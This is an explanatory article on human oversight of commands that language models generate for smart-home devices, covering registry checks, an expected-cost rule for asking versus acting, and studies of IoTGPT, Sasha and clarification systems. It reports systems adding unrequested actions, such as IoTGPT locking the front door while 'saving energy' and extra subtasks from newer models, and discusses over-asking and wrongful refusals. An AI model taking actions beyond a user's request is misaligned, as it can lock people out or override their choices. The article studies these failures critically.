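# Human oversight of device commands generated by language models in smart homes

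## From a spoken request to a device command

In a smart home, software controls lamps, heating, locks and other devices over a network. Older voice assistants matched what a person said against a fixed list of phrases. Newer ones, such as Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, use a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) to turn loosely worded speech into device commands. A device command is a structured instruction to one device, such as "living room light, set brightness, 40". Human oversight means anything a person can do to prevent, approve, stop or reverse a command. The stakes differ from those of a chat conversation because device commands have physical effects, such as unlocking a door or heating a room. But oversight can make a smart home less convenient than a wall switch if the system asks for approval before turning on every lamp.

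Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *TRAIL*, describe a home with four devices: a lamp in the living room, a lamp on the balcony, a thermostat in the living room and a lock on the front door. Each lamp turns on and off and has a brightness setting from 0 to 100. The thermostat accepts temperatures from 16 to 30°C, and the lock can only lock or unlock.

### The path of one request

The owner of this home can first intervene before anyone says "dim the living room light to 40". In Home Assistant, an open-source platform for running a home, the owner chooses which devices a voice assistant can reach. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that without this choice, a voice command could inadvertently operate a lock or a garage door. If the owner leaves the front-door lock off the list, the voice assistant can't unlock the door by mistake, but it also can't lock the door when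 asked.

Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines* lists four stages for handling a spoken request. Wake-word detection listens for a phrase such as "okay nabu", speech to text transcribes the audio, intent recognition identifies what the person wants, and text to speech reads out the reply in a synthetic voice.

Problems can begin as soon as a home assistant picks up speech. In *Reject or Not?*, Men, Hu and colleagues (2025) labelled whether an assistant should respond to each of 11,913 user utterances from manufacturers' logs. Their "reject" categories contain 595 utterances, or about one in twenty. Some are garbled transcriptions, machine sounds or remarks to someone else in the room. The largest group, with 232 utterances, consists of clear but unreasonable commands, such as setting an air conditioner to 40°C. At this stage, a person can do little except repeat the request or cancel it.

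The text may never reach a language model. By default, Home Assistant's older, non-AI assistant handles commands first, and only those it cannot understand go to the model, according to *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). The model receives the text along with a description of the home drawn from the device registry, which lists rooms, devices, operations and allowed values. One example prompt, in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), lists a bedroom light as on, at brightness 65 within a range of 0 to 100. It also includes an instruction to write "error_input" if the request concerns a device or attribute that does not exist. For the living room lamp, the model should write a command with the device, the brightness operation and the value 40.

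Before settling on a command, the system can ask a person a clarifying question, such as "Which light?", to get missing information. Once a specific command is ready to run, the system can ask the person to approve it with a confirmation, such as "Unlock the front door?"

Home Assistant then checks the command by comparing the model's arguments with a schema, a formal description of the values an operation takes. If the call fails, the error goes back to the model, which can try again. The sample code allows ten rounds without involving the user. Developers can also label an operation "destructive", and an operation without a label counts as destructive. The label is only advice to the model and doesn't by itself block the call or involve the user.

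If the command passes, the platform sends it to the lamp and reports back. In Home Assistant's *Conversation API*, the report lists which targets succeeded and which failed, and includes a sentence to read aloud. It also has a flag for whether the assistant expects a follow-up, which keeps the conversation open after a question. The user's last chance to step in comes after the command has run, when they hear the reply, look at the lamp, and say "no, the other one" or reach for the switch.

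### Invalid, ambiguous and unwanted

An invalid command is one the home cannot carry out. If the model translates "turn on the bedroom air conditioner" literally, the resulting command is invalid because this home has no such device. Translating "set the balcony light to 150" literally also produces an invalid command, because the value is out of range. A misplaced colon also makes a command invalid.

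"Turn off the light" is ambiguous in a home with two lamps because it could mean either one. "Make it a bit warmer" is ambiguous about how much to raise the temperature. Larger homes offer more chances for confusion. *MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test built from synthetic spoken conversations, generates ambiguity from three sources: two devices with the same name, two rooms of the same type, and two devices of the same type in one room.

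An unwanted command is one the home can carry out but the user did not want. For example, if someone says "good night, secure the front door" and the model writes an unlock command, the home can carry it out because the door exists, unlocking is one of its operations, and the syntax is valid.

A registry check catches only invalid commands. With whole-number settings, each of the two lamps accepts 103 commands (on, off and 101 brightness levels), the thermostat accepts 15 and the lock 2, for a total of 223 valid commands. The check tests whether the model's command is one of these, without using the user's sentence. Unlocking the front door therefore passes whether the user said "let my sister in" or "good night". If the user says "turn off the light", a command to turn off either lamp passes, so the check cannot show which lamp the user meant.

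Worse, an impossible request can produce a valid command. When asked to control the missing bedroom air conditioner, two of the small models that Masood and colleagues tested adjusted the living room thermostat instead. The registry check would have allowed this command because that thermostat exists.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Among the 2025 models that Chen and colleagues tested, the strongest, from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, most often erred by setting a wrong value, such as the wrong speaker volume. Models with downloadable weights more often acted when no action was due or picked the wrong device. Operating the wrong oven or door, to use the paper's examples, is more serious than the nuisance of a wrong volume, but in each case the faulty command may be entirely valid.

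### Act, repair, ask or refuse

A system can respond to a doubtful command in four ways. It can act anyway. It can repair the command automatically by having the model generate it again after an error. It can ask the user, which counts as escalation because the user then makes the decision. Or it can refuse to act and say so.

Automatic repair works well for a misplaced colon, because the speaker could have meant only one command. It works much less well for a value of "150" when the maximum is 100. Lowering the value to 100 satisfies the schema, but the speaker may have said "50" or "15", and the device would then carry out a command the speaker didn't want. Refusal is appropriate when a command names an air conditioner that the home doesn't have. When a request could mean either of two lamps, asking which one is appropriate, but a system with no way to ask can only refuse or guess.

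Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, define error rates for two opposite failures. Their software reviews each action that an AI agent proposes and sends it to one of three outcomes: execute, ask or refuse. The over-ask rate is the share of cases in which the system asks, out of all those in which it should simply have acted. The under-ask rate is the share in which it acts, out of all those in which it should have asked. In symbols:

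- over-ask rate = Pr(system asks | acting was correct)
- under-ask rate = Pr(system acts | asking was correct)

The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. If 90 of 100 requests need no question and 10 do, a system with an over-ask rate of 10% and an under-ask rate of 20% asks 9 needless questions and 8 useful ones. More than half of the questions the household hears are needless, even though the over-ask rate is only 10%. Neither rate is enough on its own, since a system that never asks has an over-ask rate of zero. One model in the same study over-asked in under 4% of cases and under-asked in more than 57%.

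Someone also has to decide when the system should have asked the user a question, and people disagree about this. Chen and colleagues paired some of their tasks with a cautious user and others with a permissive one, so the correct label for the same action could depend on the user. Both rates also give a missed question about a lamp the same weight as one about a lock, so a system needs a separate measure of how serious each mistake is.

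### The expected-cost rule

The usual way of taking consequences into account goes back to 1999, when Eric Horvitz described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. For each message the user opened, a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

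Horvitz gave each of the system's three options (acting, asking and doing nothing) one value if the user has a particular goal and another if the user does not. Acting, for example, is worth less when the user does not have the goal. An option's expected value is the average of its two values, weighted by the probability that the user has the goal. Plotted against that probability, each option's expected value forms a straight line, and the best option at any point is the one with the highest line. With typical values, the lines cross to give two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

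For device commands a simpler special case will do. The user has already made a request, so doing nothing can drop out for the moment. Let p be the probability that the proposed command is the one the user wants, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a question. A correct action costs nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × L on average, while asking costs c, so the system should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

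Dividing both sides by L gives 1 − p > c/L, or p < 1 − c/L. The system asks when p is below the confidence threshold, 1 − c/L, and acts when p is above it.

This example assumes a model that is 90% likely to be right and measures harm in units of the annoyance caused by one question (c = 1). Switching the wrong lamp is about as annoying as two questions, and operating the lock wrongly is as bad as a hundred.

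| | Lamp | Front-door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong action, L | 2 | 100 |
| Expected loss from acting, (1 − 0.9) × L | 0.2 | 10 |
| Cost of a question, c | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | act | ask |
| Threshold, 1 − c/L | 0.5 | 0.99 |

A model that is equally confident about two commands should carry out the one for a lamp but ask the user before operating a lock, because a mistake with the lock could do more harm. At 90% confidence, the model should ask if a mistake would be more than 10 times as bad as bothering the user with a question. A thermostat command could fall on either side of that threshold, depending on whether anyone is home to notice the cold.

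A mistake with the lamp does little harm, largely because the user can correct it with a few words. Correction helps much less when a door has been unlocked all night. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares asking now with acting and being corrected later. In a question-answering test where simulated users could easily correct it, the assistant often calculated that asking would bring no benefit.

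Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea of a classifier that can decline to answer back to 1970 work by Chow and by Hellman. In Chow's version for two classes, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents it, the classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c, which is the threshold above with the loss from every mistake set to 1. Horvitz let the values of the outcomes vary with the user's situation, so that an unwanted action counts as worse when the user is concentrating on another task.

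That flexibility is still useful with language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model estimate how much an answer would improve its final choice, and ask only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In one test they mixed a guessing game about animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. With a very low penalty per question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best single confidence threshold. A home with both lamps and locks also mixes low and high stakes, so a single threshold for the whole house looks like a poor design.

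### What the rule takes for granted

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that commands the system rates 90% likely to be right should be right nine times in ten. In the lock example, if the model reports 99.5%, the calculated loss from acting is 0.5, which is less than the loss from asking a question, so the system acts. But if commands with that score are right only 90% of the time, the average loss is actually 10. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. High thresholds are also hard to verify in a single home. A household that gives two lock commands a day to a system that is right 99% of the time would see, on average, one error about every fifty days.

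It also needs known losses, and there are no standard figures for the harm of leaving a door unlocked. LookOut started with default values and let users change them or set the two thresholds directly. In a home, the loss depends more on the command and the time than on the device, since unlocking a door at 2 a.m. is riskier than locking it at noon. The burden of a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties for interrupting a person and for the time the answer takes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds penalties for questions that are hard to read or unlikely to be useful.

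Finally, the rule assumes that the user answers correctly, an assumption Wang and colleagues state explicitly for their model. People mishear, answer for the wrong lamp, or say yes out of habit. *CAPTURE* (2026), on assistants that store personal preferences, drops the assumption and counts the risk of a wrong answer as well as the burden of the question. In the notation used here, if a fraction e of answers is wrong and each wrong answer leads to a wrong action, the expected loss from asking is c + e × L, and the threshold falls to 1 − e − c/L. With 2% of answers wrong, the expected loss from asking about the lock is 3, still well below the 10 from acting at 90% confidence. With 10% wrong, it is 11, so unlocking the door without asking becomes the better of the two. Bringing back the option of doing nothing solves this problem. If refusing only makes the user walk to the front door, which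 is perhaps as inconvenient as answering three questions, it is better than either asking or unlocking.

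## IoTGPT: test in a simulated home, then ask the user

*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents IoTGPT, a research prototype from January 2026 built for SmartThings, Samsung's home platform. IoTGPT drafts a full set of device commands, tests them in a simulated copy of the home, and repairs the errors it finds. It asks the user questions only after these steps, and the user can then correct any remaining errors. The paper's main example is the request "make the bedroom ready for sleep".

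### Decompose, Derive and Refine

The bedroom request specifies a room and a purpose but no device, operation or value. IoTGPT first has the model classify the request as one of three types. A direct control command, like this one, runs at once. A trigger-action rule runs whenever a condition is met, such as turning on a light when someone enters the room. A device query only asks for information.

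In the Decompose stage, the model breaks the request into subtasks, each for one device. The software first fetches the list of connected devices and their functions, so the model is less likely to plan for motorised blinds in a bedroom that has none. The three subtasks it proposes for the bedroom are to adjust the air conditioner's temperature, set the humidifier's level and dim the sleep light.

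The Derive stage turns each subtask into device commands that follow the rules of SmartThings' API, the interface through which outside software controls devices. The API's documentation is 9.3 megabytes, so the software retrieves only the parts relevant to the subtask. The air conditioner needs three commands, which turn it on, set its mode and set its temperature. Because the user mentioned neither a mode nor a temperature, the model writes the placeholders "mode_value" and "temperature_value". If the user had asked for 20°C, the model would have put that number in the command.

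The Refine stage replaces the placeholders with settings based on the user's past behaviour. Someone who usually sleeps in a cool room might get cooling mode and 20°C. If IoTGPT has no relevant record, it picks a conservative default and flags the choice for the user to review.

Yu and colleagues chose placeholders because asking for every missing value would burden the user. *Explore, Select, Derive, and Recall* (2023), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, describes MobileGPT, which operates phone apps on a user's behalf. If someone tells MobileGPT to send a message to Bob without giving the message, it asks what to write. The difference makes sense because a bedroom temperature has a plausible default, unlike a message to Bob. But some home settings have no safe default, such as how long to leave a door unlocked for a visitor, and IoTGPT's design doesn't treat them separately.

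### The trial run

Before sending any commands to the real devices, IoTGPT runs the whole sequence on simulated devices that mirror them. It then checks the log for commands that violated the API's rules or failed while running. If it finds an error, it sends the error message to the model and asks it to revise only the faulty commands. IoTGPT repeats the test with the revised sequence until it finds no errors or reaches a retry limit, for example 3 to 5 rounds.

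If the model had set the air conditioner to a "sleep" mode that the unit lacks, the simulated unit would reject the command. The model might then replace "sleep" with "cooling" and leave the other commands unchanged, and the second run would pass. The user would not be told about the correction, which most people would prefer.

Home Assistant's sample code also returns errors to the model, for up to ten rounds, but it sends each command that passes the check to a real device. This hardly matters for a single lamp, but if a sequence of six or seven commands fails halfway through, it can leave the light off, the air conditioner running in the wrong mode and the humidifier untouched. A trial run in simulation finds the failure before anything in the room has changed, but it cannot find faults that exist only in the real room, such as a humidifier that has run out of water.

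Another advantage of the log is that it does not depend on the model's assessment of its own work. *SmartHomeSecure* (2026) offers some evidence that this matters. Its researchers planted errors in smart-home configuration files and asked four language models to find and repair them. Three of the models found all the errors. The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, reported no errors in 12 faulty files, which were among the longest in the test at more than 2,000 lines each. When the researchers gave it the error information, it returned either nothing or text that the software could not read. Yet when the researchers checked the models' repairs by hand, every one was correct. This supports letting a model repair errors that other software has found, provided the model can handle the length of the file. However, the planted errors had known right answers, unlike a choice such as the temperature of somebody's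 bedroom.

### When the user sees the plan

Yu and colleagues give two slightly inconsistent descriptions of the user's role. In their overview of the system, the user routinely reviews the proposal after the Refine stage and changes it if necessary, and IoTGPT then sends the finished commands to SmartThings. In their detailed account of error correction, the user's involvement is optional. IoTGPT escalates to the user if errors remain after the last round of automatic repair, and the user can also step in to override a setting. When the user steps in, the model briefly explains the commands and the user replies in ordinary language.

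If review is routine, the user has to confirm every request, even one to switch on a single lamp. If the user instead reviews only plans in which the software still finds errors, a plan with valid commands that sets an unpleasant bedroom temperature can run without review. Direct control commands then run immediately, leaving the user no time to object. A trigger-action rule leaves more time because nothing happens until its condition is met, but by then the user may have forgotten about the rule.

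The content of the explanation matters as much as its timing. A person reviewing a bedroom plan needs to see each device and the value it will be set to, but doesn't need to know how the commands work. For example, a user who finds 20°C too cold would object to "I'll set the air conditioner to 20°C" but would have no reason to object to "I'll adjust the air conditioner." MobileGPT shows people a visual summary of the subtasks and actions it has carried out, so that someone who wasn't watching can find the step that went wrong and fix it by demonstrating the right taps on the screen.

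### "Leave out the humidifier and play music"

A user who reviews the bedroom plan might reply, "Leave out the humidifier and play music." The system processes these two requests differently.

To leave out the humidifier, IoTGPT only has to delete that subtask and its commands. Playing music is a new subtask with no commands yet, so IoTGPT returns to the Derive stage, where the model looks up the relevant documentation and writes commands for, say, a bedroom speaker, with a placeholder for the volume. The Refine stage then fills in the volume. IoTGPT doesn't repeat the Decompose stage because the user has already supplied the subtask.

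The correction also affects later requests through two stores of information. One is the task memory, which has three levels. The top level holds requests, such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep". Each request links to subtasks on the second level, which holds the commands with their placeholders. Several requests can share a subtask, so the commands for adjusting the air conditioner also serve "keep the kitchen cool". The third level holds the values used in a particular context. Under the keyword "sleeping", for example, it might hold cooling mode and 20°C.

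The other store is the preference table, which describes what the user likes without tying it to a device. It lists a preferred level for air quality, brightness, humidity, noise, temperature and security, such as "low" for temperature. Contexts such as sleeping and exercising have separate tables. IoTGPT uses a model to infer the levels from the history of device use, either periodically (such as once a day) or when a table is out of date. A user who likes a cool bedroom can therefore get a suitable fan speed in a room with no air conditioner, even if they have never used the fan.

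For the bedroom correction, the design implies these changes:

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight's plan | Air conditioner, humidifier, light | Air conditioner, light, music |
| Request in task memory | Linked to the same three subtasks | Link to the humidifier gone, link to music added |
| Subtasks in task memory | Nothing about music | Commands for playing music, with a placeholder for volume |
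| Values for "sleeping" | Mode and temperature | Mode, temperature and music volume |
| Preference table for "sleeping" | Levels from past device use | The same at first, possibly different after the next update |

Storing the correction saves the user from repeating it every night, but the system can then apply it too widely. The user might have left out the humidifier only because it was empty and want it back tomorrow, but Yu and colleagues describe no way to limit a correction to one evening. The preference table could also extend the user's choice of music to other devices. If a few nights of music raise the preferred noise level for sleeping, a later plan might leave the television on at bedtime. It is sensible to guess a fan speed from a preference for cool air, but liking music at night is weak evidence of liking television.

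The humidifier might even return during the same round of replanning, because Refine can add subtasks when the preference table suggests them. For a user who strongly prefers security, it may add locking the windows to the bedroom plan. A strong preference for humid air could likewise bring back the humidifier, unless the model also receives a record that the user removed it. MobileGPT deals with a similar problem by adding a short note about each repair to the model's next prompt. Without the note, the model could repeat its mistake or redo something the user had already done.

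MobileGPT also provides the better evidence that stored corrections help. Its researchers tested it on 80 phone tasks. With human repair switched off, it completed 82.5% on both the first and second runs, so memory alone did not improve its success rate. In another experiment, the researchers repaired each failed task by hand and let MobileGPT save the result. When they gave it the same tasks with different details, it completed 79 of 80 (98.75%). In Gmail, for instance, it had confused two buttons that looked the same, and after one repair it pressed the right one. The system's own developers made these corrections, and each task had a definite right answer. Household corrections are often vaguer, which is also a problem for TRAIL, another home system that remembers them.

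### Results on 97 tasks

Yu and colleagues compared IoTGPT with two earlier research systems: Sasha, which works out actions for vague requests, and SAGE, which lets the model plan its own sequence of steps. They used 97 tasks for a virtual home with 26 devices, made up of 55 direct control commands, 32 trigger-action rules and 10 device queries. They took 35 tasks from Sasha's dataset and 47 from SAGE's, and wrote the other 15 themselves. Human annotators had labelled the correct commands for the tasks from both datasets. The researchers ran every system on four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5) and averaged the results of three runs.

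IoTGPT went through the tasks twice, first with an empty memory and then with the memory it had built up and the same tasks reworded. On GPT-4o, Sasha completed 48 of the 97 tasks (49.48%). IoTGPT's best result with an empty memory was 81 tasks (83.51%). The relative gains in the paper imply that it completed about 89 tasks (91.75%) with a full memory on GPT-4o. The summary of results describes this as a success rate "up to 85.43% higher" than the older systems', which is the relative increase from 48 tasks to 89. The gain is about 42 percentage points. SAGE usually did better than Sasha, except on Gemini 3 Flash, but did worse than IoTGPT on every model.

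A task counted as a success if IoTGPT produced and ran all the required commands, regardless of the personalised settings, so turning on the right air conditioner at an uncomfortable temperature would count. The test shows how well IoTGPT chooses devices and operations, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people would like the result.

With an empty memory, IoTGPT added at least one command that was not in the labelled answer in 8 to 21 of 97 tasks (8.25% to 21.65%), depending on the model. For "If there's no one at home, save energy", it turned off the appliances and also locked the door. Yu and colleagues argue that many such additions are useful and that some users might consider the lock essential. That may be true of a family leaving for work, but if the presence sensor misses somebody who has stepped into the garden without a key, the extra command locks them out. A system should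 ask before adding a command that affects a lock, even if most people would welcome it, because the user didn't request it.

IoTGPT's success rate was lower on the more capable GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash than on the older GPT-4o. According to Yu and colleagues, the newer models proposed more additional subtasks, which raised the rate of extra commands and lowered the success rate. This is a convincing explanation for the extra commands, but the lower success rate is harder to reconcile with the paper's definition of success, under which extra commands should do no harm as long as the required ones are present. Either the scoring was stricter than the definition, or the newer models also left out some required commands.

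IoTGPT was faster than both SAGE and Sasha. SAGE took up to 151 seconds on one instruction, and the energy-saving request cost up to $4.20 in model fees. With an empty memory, IoTGPT was faster than Sasha but cost more, because it calls the model at several stages. A full memory cut its response time by a further 34.44% and its cost by 25.33%, making it the fastest and cheapest of the three. The comparison of time and cost used only GPT-4o.

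Yu and colleagues also tested IoTGPT with parts removed to see what each contributed. Without the breakdown into subtasks, a full memory improved the success rate by only 1.37%, compared with 9.87% for the complete system, because reworded whole requests often didn't match the stored ones. Without memory, the success rate fell by 1.31% on the reworded tasks. They didn't remove the simulated home, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the trial runs caught, how many rounds the repairs took, or how often errors were left for the user.

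The 97-task comparison also ran with all user feedback switched off. This kept it fair, because a helpful user could have corrected mistakes by any of the three systems. The success rates therefore describe IoTGPT without human oversight, and the memory used in the second pass contained no user corrections.

The results still allow a rough estimate of when routine review is worthwhile. If 8 of 97 plans fail, about one in twelve is wrong. If the user spots every mistake, reviewing every plan is worthwhile only when a wrong plan is, on average, at least twelve times as bad as the annoyance of a review. If the user spots only half of the mistakes, a wrong plan has to be about twenty-four times as bad. A lamp in the wrong state falls well short of either figure, and an unlocked front door probably exceeds both. Reviewing every plan is therefore too much work for lamps, but reviewing only the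 errors that remain after the simulated test would miss lock commands that are valid but wrong.

### Two studies with 15 people

The same 15 people, aged 24 to 32, took part in two user studies. Fourteen had used a conversational assistant, but only four had experience with a smart-home platform.

The first study tested personalisation. Participants judged the results of eight requests, such as "Help me cool off", first in a home with nine devices and then in another where a fan, a smart window and a camera had replaced some of them. They rated how well each system included the necessary commands, chose suitable devices and adjusted their settings. On a seven-point scale, IoTGPT's average ratings ranged from 5.57 to 6.28, SAGE's from 3.04 to 3.90 and Sasha's from 1.93 to 2.47.

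The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 records of device use and explained the resulting preferences to the participants, because collecting enough of each participant's own device history would have taken too long. People can judge whether 20°C suits an imaginary person who likes cool rooms, but they are less likely to notice the small annoyances that would make them correct a plan in their own bedroom.

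In the second study, participants set up three trigger-action rules with the SmartThings app, SAGE and both versions of IoTGPT. The easiest rule turned on the dining room light when the fridge opened. The other two prepared the house for a film and the bedroom for sleep. IoTGPT produced correct commands in every scenario. SAGE failed at the two harder rules for every participant, often because it treated them as commands to carry out immediately. If it made this mistake with a request for cinema lighting whenever the television is on, it would dim the lights at once and create no rule for the next film.

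With a full memory, IoTGPT took about 69% to 76% less time than with an empty one. Participants reported the lowest workload with the full-memory version and gave it the highest usability score. But the researchers had filled that memory from the 97 tasks beforehand, so the result shows how IoTGPT might perform after long use if the stored plans suit the household. With an empty memory, IoTGPT was significantly faster than the app only for the hardest rule.

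Neither study measured how often people corrected a plan, how long a correction took or whether it had the intended effect. In the first, participants rated finished results. The second timed IoTGPT from when a participant sent the request until the commands were in place, and did not report review time separately. Since IoTGPT's commands were correct in every scenario, there may have been little to correct. High usability scores are therefore weak evidence of how people would fare when a plan went wrong.

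The MobileGPT study did test that situation, with 23 participants and a phone. Participants had MobileGPT change a contact's phone number. It was set up to make mistakes at three points, and they were not told which mistakes to expect. They rated the usability of the repair tools at 64.6 out of 100, which the paper describes as "ok", but considered the tools necessary (4.7 out of 5) and effective (4.8). On average, they wanted the system to be right 96% of the time if they could not repair its mistakes, but would accept 84%, or four times as many mistakes, if they could.

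Applying that figure to a home would be risky. Participants said what they would tolerate after a short session, without having lived with an 84% success rate. *Explore, Select, Derive, and Recall* acknowledges that even on a phone, repair cannot undo some actions, such as sending a message. MobileGPT can ask for confirmation before a risky step, but the model itself decides which steps are risky.

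### The television at volume 100

One participant in the IoTGPT studies said there should be a safeguard after reporting a more alarming mistake: "The system suddenly raised the TV volume to 100." Yu and colleagues don't name the system responsible. The remark appears next to criticism of SAGE, among complaints about agents that rely heavily on the model, so it isn't evidence that IoTGPT made the mistake. However, Yu and colleagues return to the example when they discuss the limits of their own prototype.

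Like a registry check, IoTGPT's trial run would have let the full-volume command through. SmartThings' *Capabilities* explains that each operation can have limits on its values, and that the platform rejects commands outside them. Google's *Smart Home Volume Trait Schema* similarly has a maximum volume for each device, with 0 as mute. If a television's maximum is 100, a simulated set would reject 130 and accept 100. The simulated living room doesn't include the sleeping child, so the log would contain no error. The model would then have nothing to repair, and the loop would end after one round.

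Automatic repair could even cause the problem. If a model requests volume 130 and is told the maximum is 100, it might request 100 next. The same could happen with a lamp's brightness. A command that dims the lights immediately instead of creating a rule would also pass the trial run.

The mistake is a mismatch between the command and what the user wanted, so better simulated devices would not solve it. *SimuHome* (2025), a test of 18 models in a simulated home, lists misunderstanding the user's goal and operating the wrong device as separate types of error. A test can detect both because its designers know what each task requires, but a system in a real home has only the user's request, which the model may have misunderstood.

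Yu and colleagues acknowledge that users of the current prototype must filter out unsafe or invented commands themselves, which adds to their burden and makes the system less usable. For future versions, they propose automatic checks that verify or adjust commands before they run. For example, if a command would set the television to 100, the system could lower the value to a safe limit such as 50 without involving the user.

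Someone has to write such limits, and a simulation needs more than a list of devices to apply them. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller simulated home, which includes indoor temperature and humidity, the time of day, outdoor weather and whether the residents are awake, asleep or away. A language model plays the resident and operates seven devices, while a separate checker looks for violations of ten written rules. One rule forbids running the heater and the air conditioner together, and another requires closed windows when everyone is out. The paper uses this home to find dangerous combinations of rules and human behaviour, but the same kind of checker could examine IoTGPT's commands before they run. If it had a rule about loud televisions at night, it would catch a command to set the volume to 100.

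The ten rules also show how easy it is to make mistakes when writing them. As worded, one rule turns the heater off when the temperature is above a threshold and nobody is home, but the formula that the checker uses joins the two conditions with "or". The formula therefore keeps the heater off whenever the house is empty, even during a hard frost, when the wording would let it run. Another rule's wording turns the humidifier on when humidity is too high, while its formula correctly turns it on when humidity is too low. A household that wrote its own limits would probably make similar mistakes, and an automatic check would then enforce them every day.

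Lowering the value automatically also means that someone who wants the television at 80 for a party would get 50, with no question and perhaps no explanation. The same limit could trigger a confirmation instead, so that the system acts on ordinary volumes and asks only about unusually loud ones. The user would have to answer an occasional question but would keep the choice. Confirmation would also work for locks, which have no intermediate setting, and perhaps only the person at home knows whether a door should be locked.

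## Vague requests: follow-up questions and menus of options

A safe volume limit only helps once the system has chosen a command. Someone who says "make it cozy" hasn't named a device, an operation or a value, so the system first has to work out what the person means. Two early papers address this problem. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant, developed in 2023, that asks for more information when it finds no relevant device. *Enhancing smart home interaction through multimodal command disambiguation* (Calò and De Russis, 2024) describes a system that offers the user several interpretations to choose from, in words or pictures. Both systems used GPT-4, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but their participants' complaints are less out of date.

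### When the home has nothing relevant

King and colleagues began with a simple prototype that gave a model the user's request and a description of the home, and instructed it to write a plan or to reject the request if no device could help. They wrote 40 vague requests and tried each in three simulated homes. The first home had only lights, the second also had a thermostat, a speaker and a television, and the third added security devices, a robot vacuum and appliances such as a coffee pot. Twenty people then rated how satisfied they would be with GPT-4's plans, giving 600 ratings in total.

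Raters were least satisfied, on average, with plans that used an unrelated device when no suitable one existed. For the request "stop cleaning after sunset", in a home with no cleaning robot, GPT-4 planned to make the smart speaker stop the cleaning. One rater objected that "speakers do not clean". Plans that included an invented device had the next-lowest average satisfaction. Across all plans, the correlation between satisfaction and the use of an unrelated device was −0.42, where −1 is a perfect negative relationship.

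People sometimes disagreed about what was irrelevant. When the request was "let the guest in" and the home had only lights, GPT-4 turned on the entry light. One rater was satisfied because the system had used the most helpful device available. Another was very unsatisfied and wanted it to say that it couldn't open the door.

Sasha has a "clarifying" step before planning to prevent irrelevant actions. The model receives the request and the device names, and checks only whether any device is relevant. If someone says "I'm tired" in the home with only lights, the model is likely to report failure, and Sasha responds with an apology and a request for more information. If the person adds "I need help waking up", the model checks again with the extra words. It can now link waking up to bright light, so it reports success, and Sasha goes on to choose devices and settings. If the person instead adds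 "I could really use some coffee", the model reports failure again. Without this step, the prototype turned on a light to help the user get ready for their coffee.

Despite its name, the step detects missing devices rather than unclear requests. In the home with a coffee pot, "I'm tired" passes this step, and Sasha starts planning without asking whether the speaker wants to wake up or go to bed.

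With GPT-4, the separate check reduced irrelevant plans from 16% of cases to about 1%, but wrongful refusals rose from zero to 4%. On these figures, the check is worthwhile unless a wrongful refusal is nearly four times as bad as an irrelevant action. We can't tell from the survey whether it is, because the prototype almost never refused wrongly and raters saw few such refusals. The check probably made people more satisfied, but King and colleagues didn't repeat the survey with it in place.

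Seven people then tried Sasha in a test home inside a laboratory. They acted out coming home, getting up in the morning and hosting a party, and then made up their own scenarios. A researcher typed in their requests and asked them to overlook the delays. Sasha refused about 6% of the 198 commands, and participants gave feedback at a rate of about 27%. They needed roughly three commands to reach each goal.

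Sasha describes a plan only after carrying it out, so this feedback came too late to prevent anything. The delay hardly matters for a reading lamp. One participant asked for a cooler tone and got deep blue, then deep red after complaining, then something "a little pink" after complaining again. It mattered more when another participant said that a friend had thrown up in the kitchen and Sasha turned on the cleaning robot. She liked the connection at first, then pointed out that a robot not designed for this would only make a mess. The relevance check couldn't have helped, since a cleaning robot is relevant to a dirty floor. Asking her to confirm the plan first would have taken a few seconds and avoided a much longer clean-up.

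Later systems changed the test for when to ask. *SMH-Bench* (2026) prompts its assistant to act if the context points to one device, function and value, and otherwise to reply with a single clarifying sentence. Under that rule, "I'm tired" should lead to a question whenever the model recognises both meanings. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) describes a chatbot that keeps Sasha's basic idea by considering whether the home's sensors can support a reminder before creating it.

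### Three versions of "cozy"

Calò and De Russis use GPT-4 to search each request for ambiguous ideas, meaning ideas that two people could interpret differently in the same home. They instruct it to ignore ambiguity about devices, so it should flag "cozy" but not "turn off the light" in a home with two lamps.

The detector matched the researchers' labels on 70% of 55 commands. It tended to ask too often, which Calò and De Russis consider the better kind of mistake in a home because it prevents misunderstandings. That preference makes sense for locks, but a household would soon tire of choosing between interpretations of "turn on the kitchen lights".

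When the detector flags a request, the model writes three captions, each describing a different way to carry it out. The prompt requires that the captions not overlap in meaning, since three descriptions of dim lighting would give the user little choice. In a test on 49 instructions, captions written under this rule were significantly more varied than those written without it. The system can show the captions as text or as pictures generated by DALL-E 3. After the user picks one, the system works out the device settings and stores the choice for later requests.

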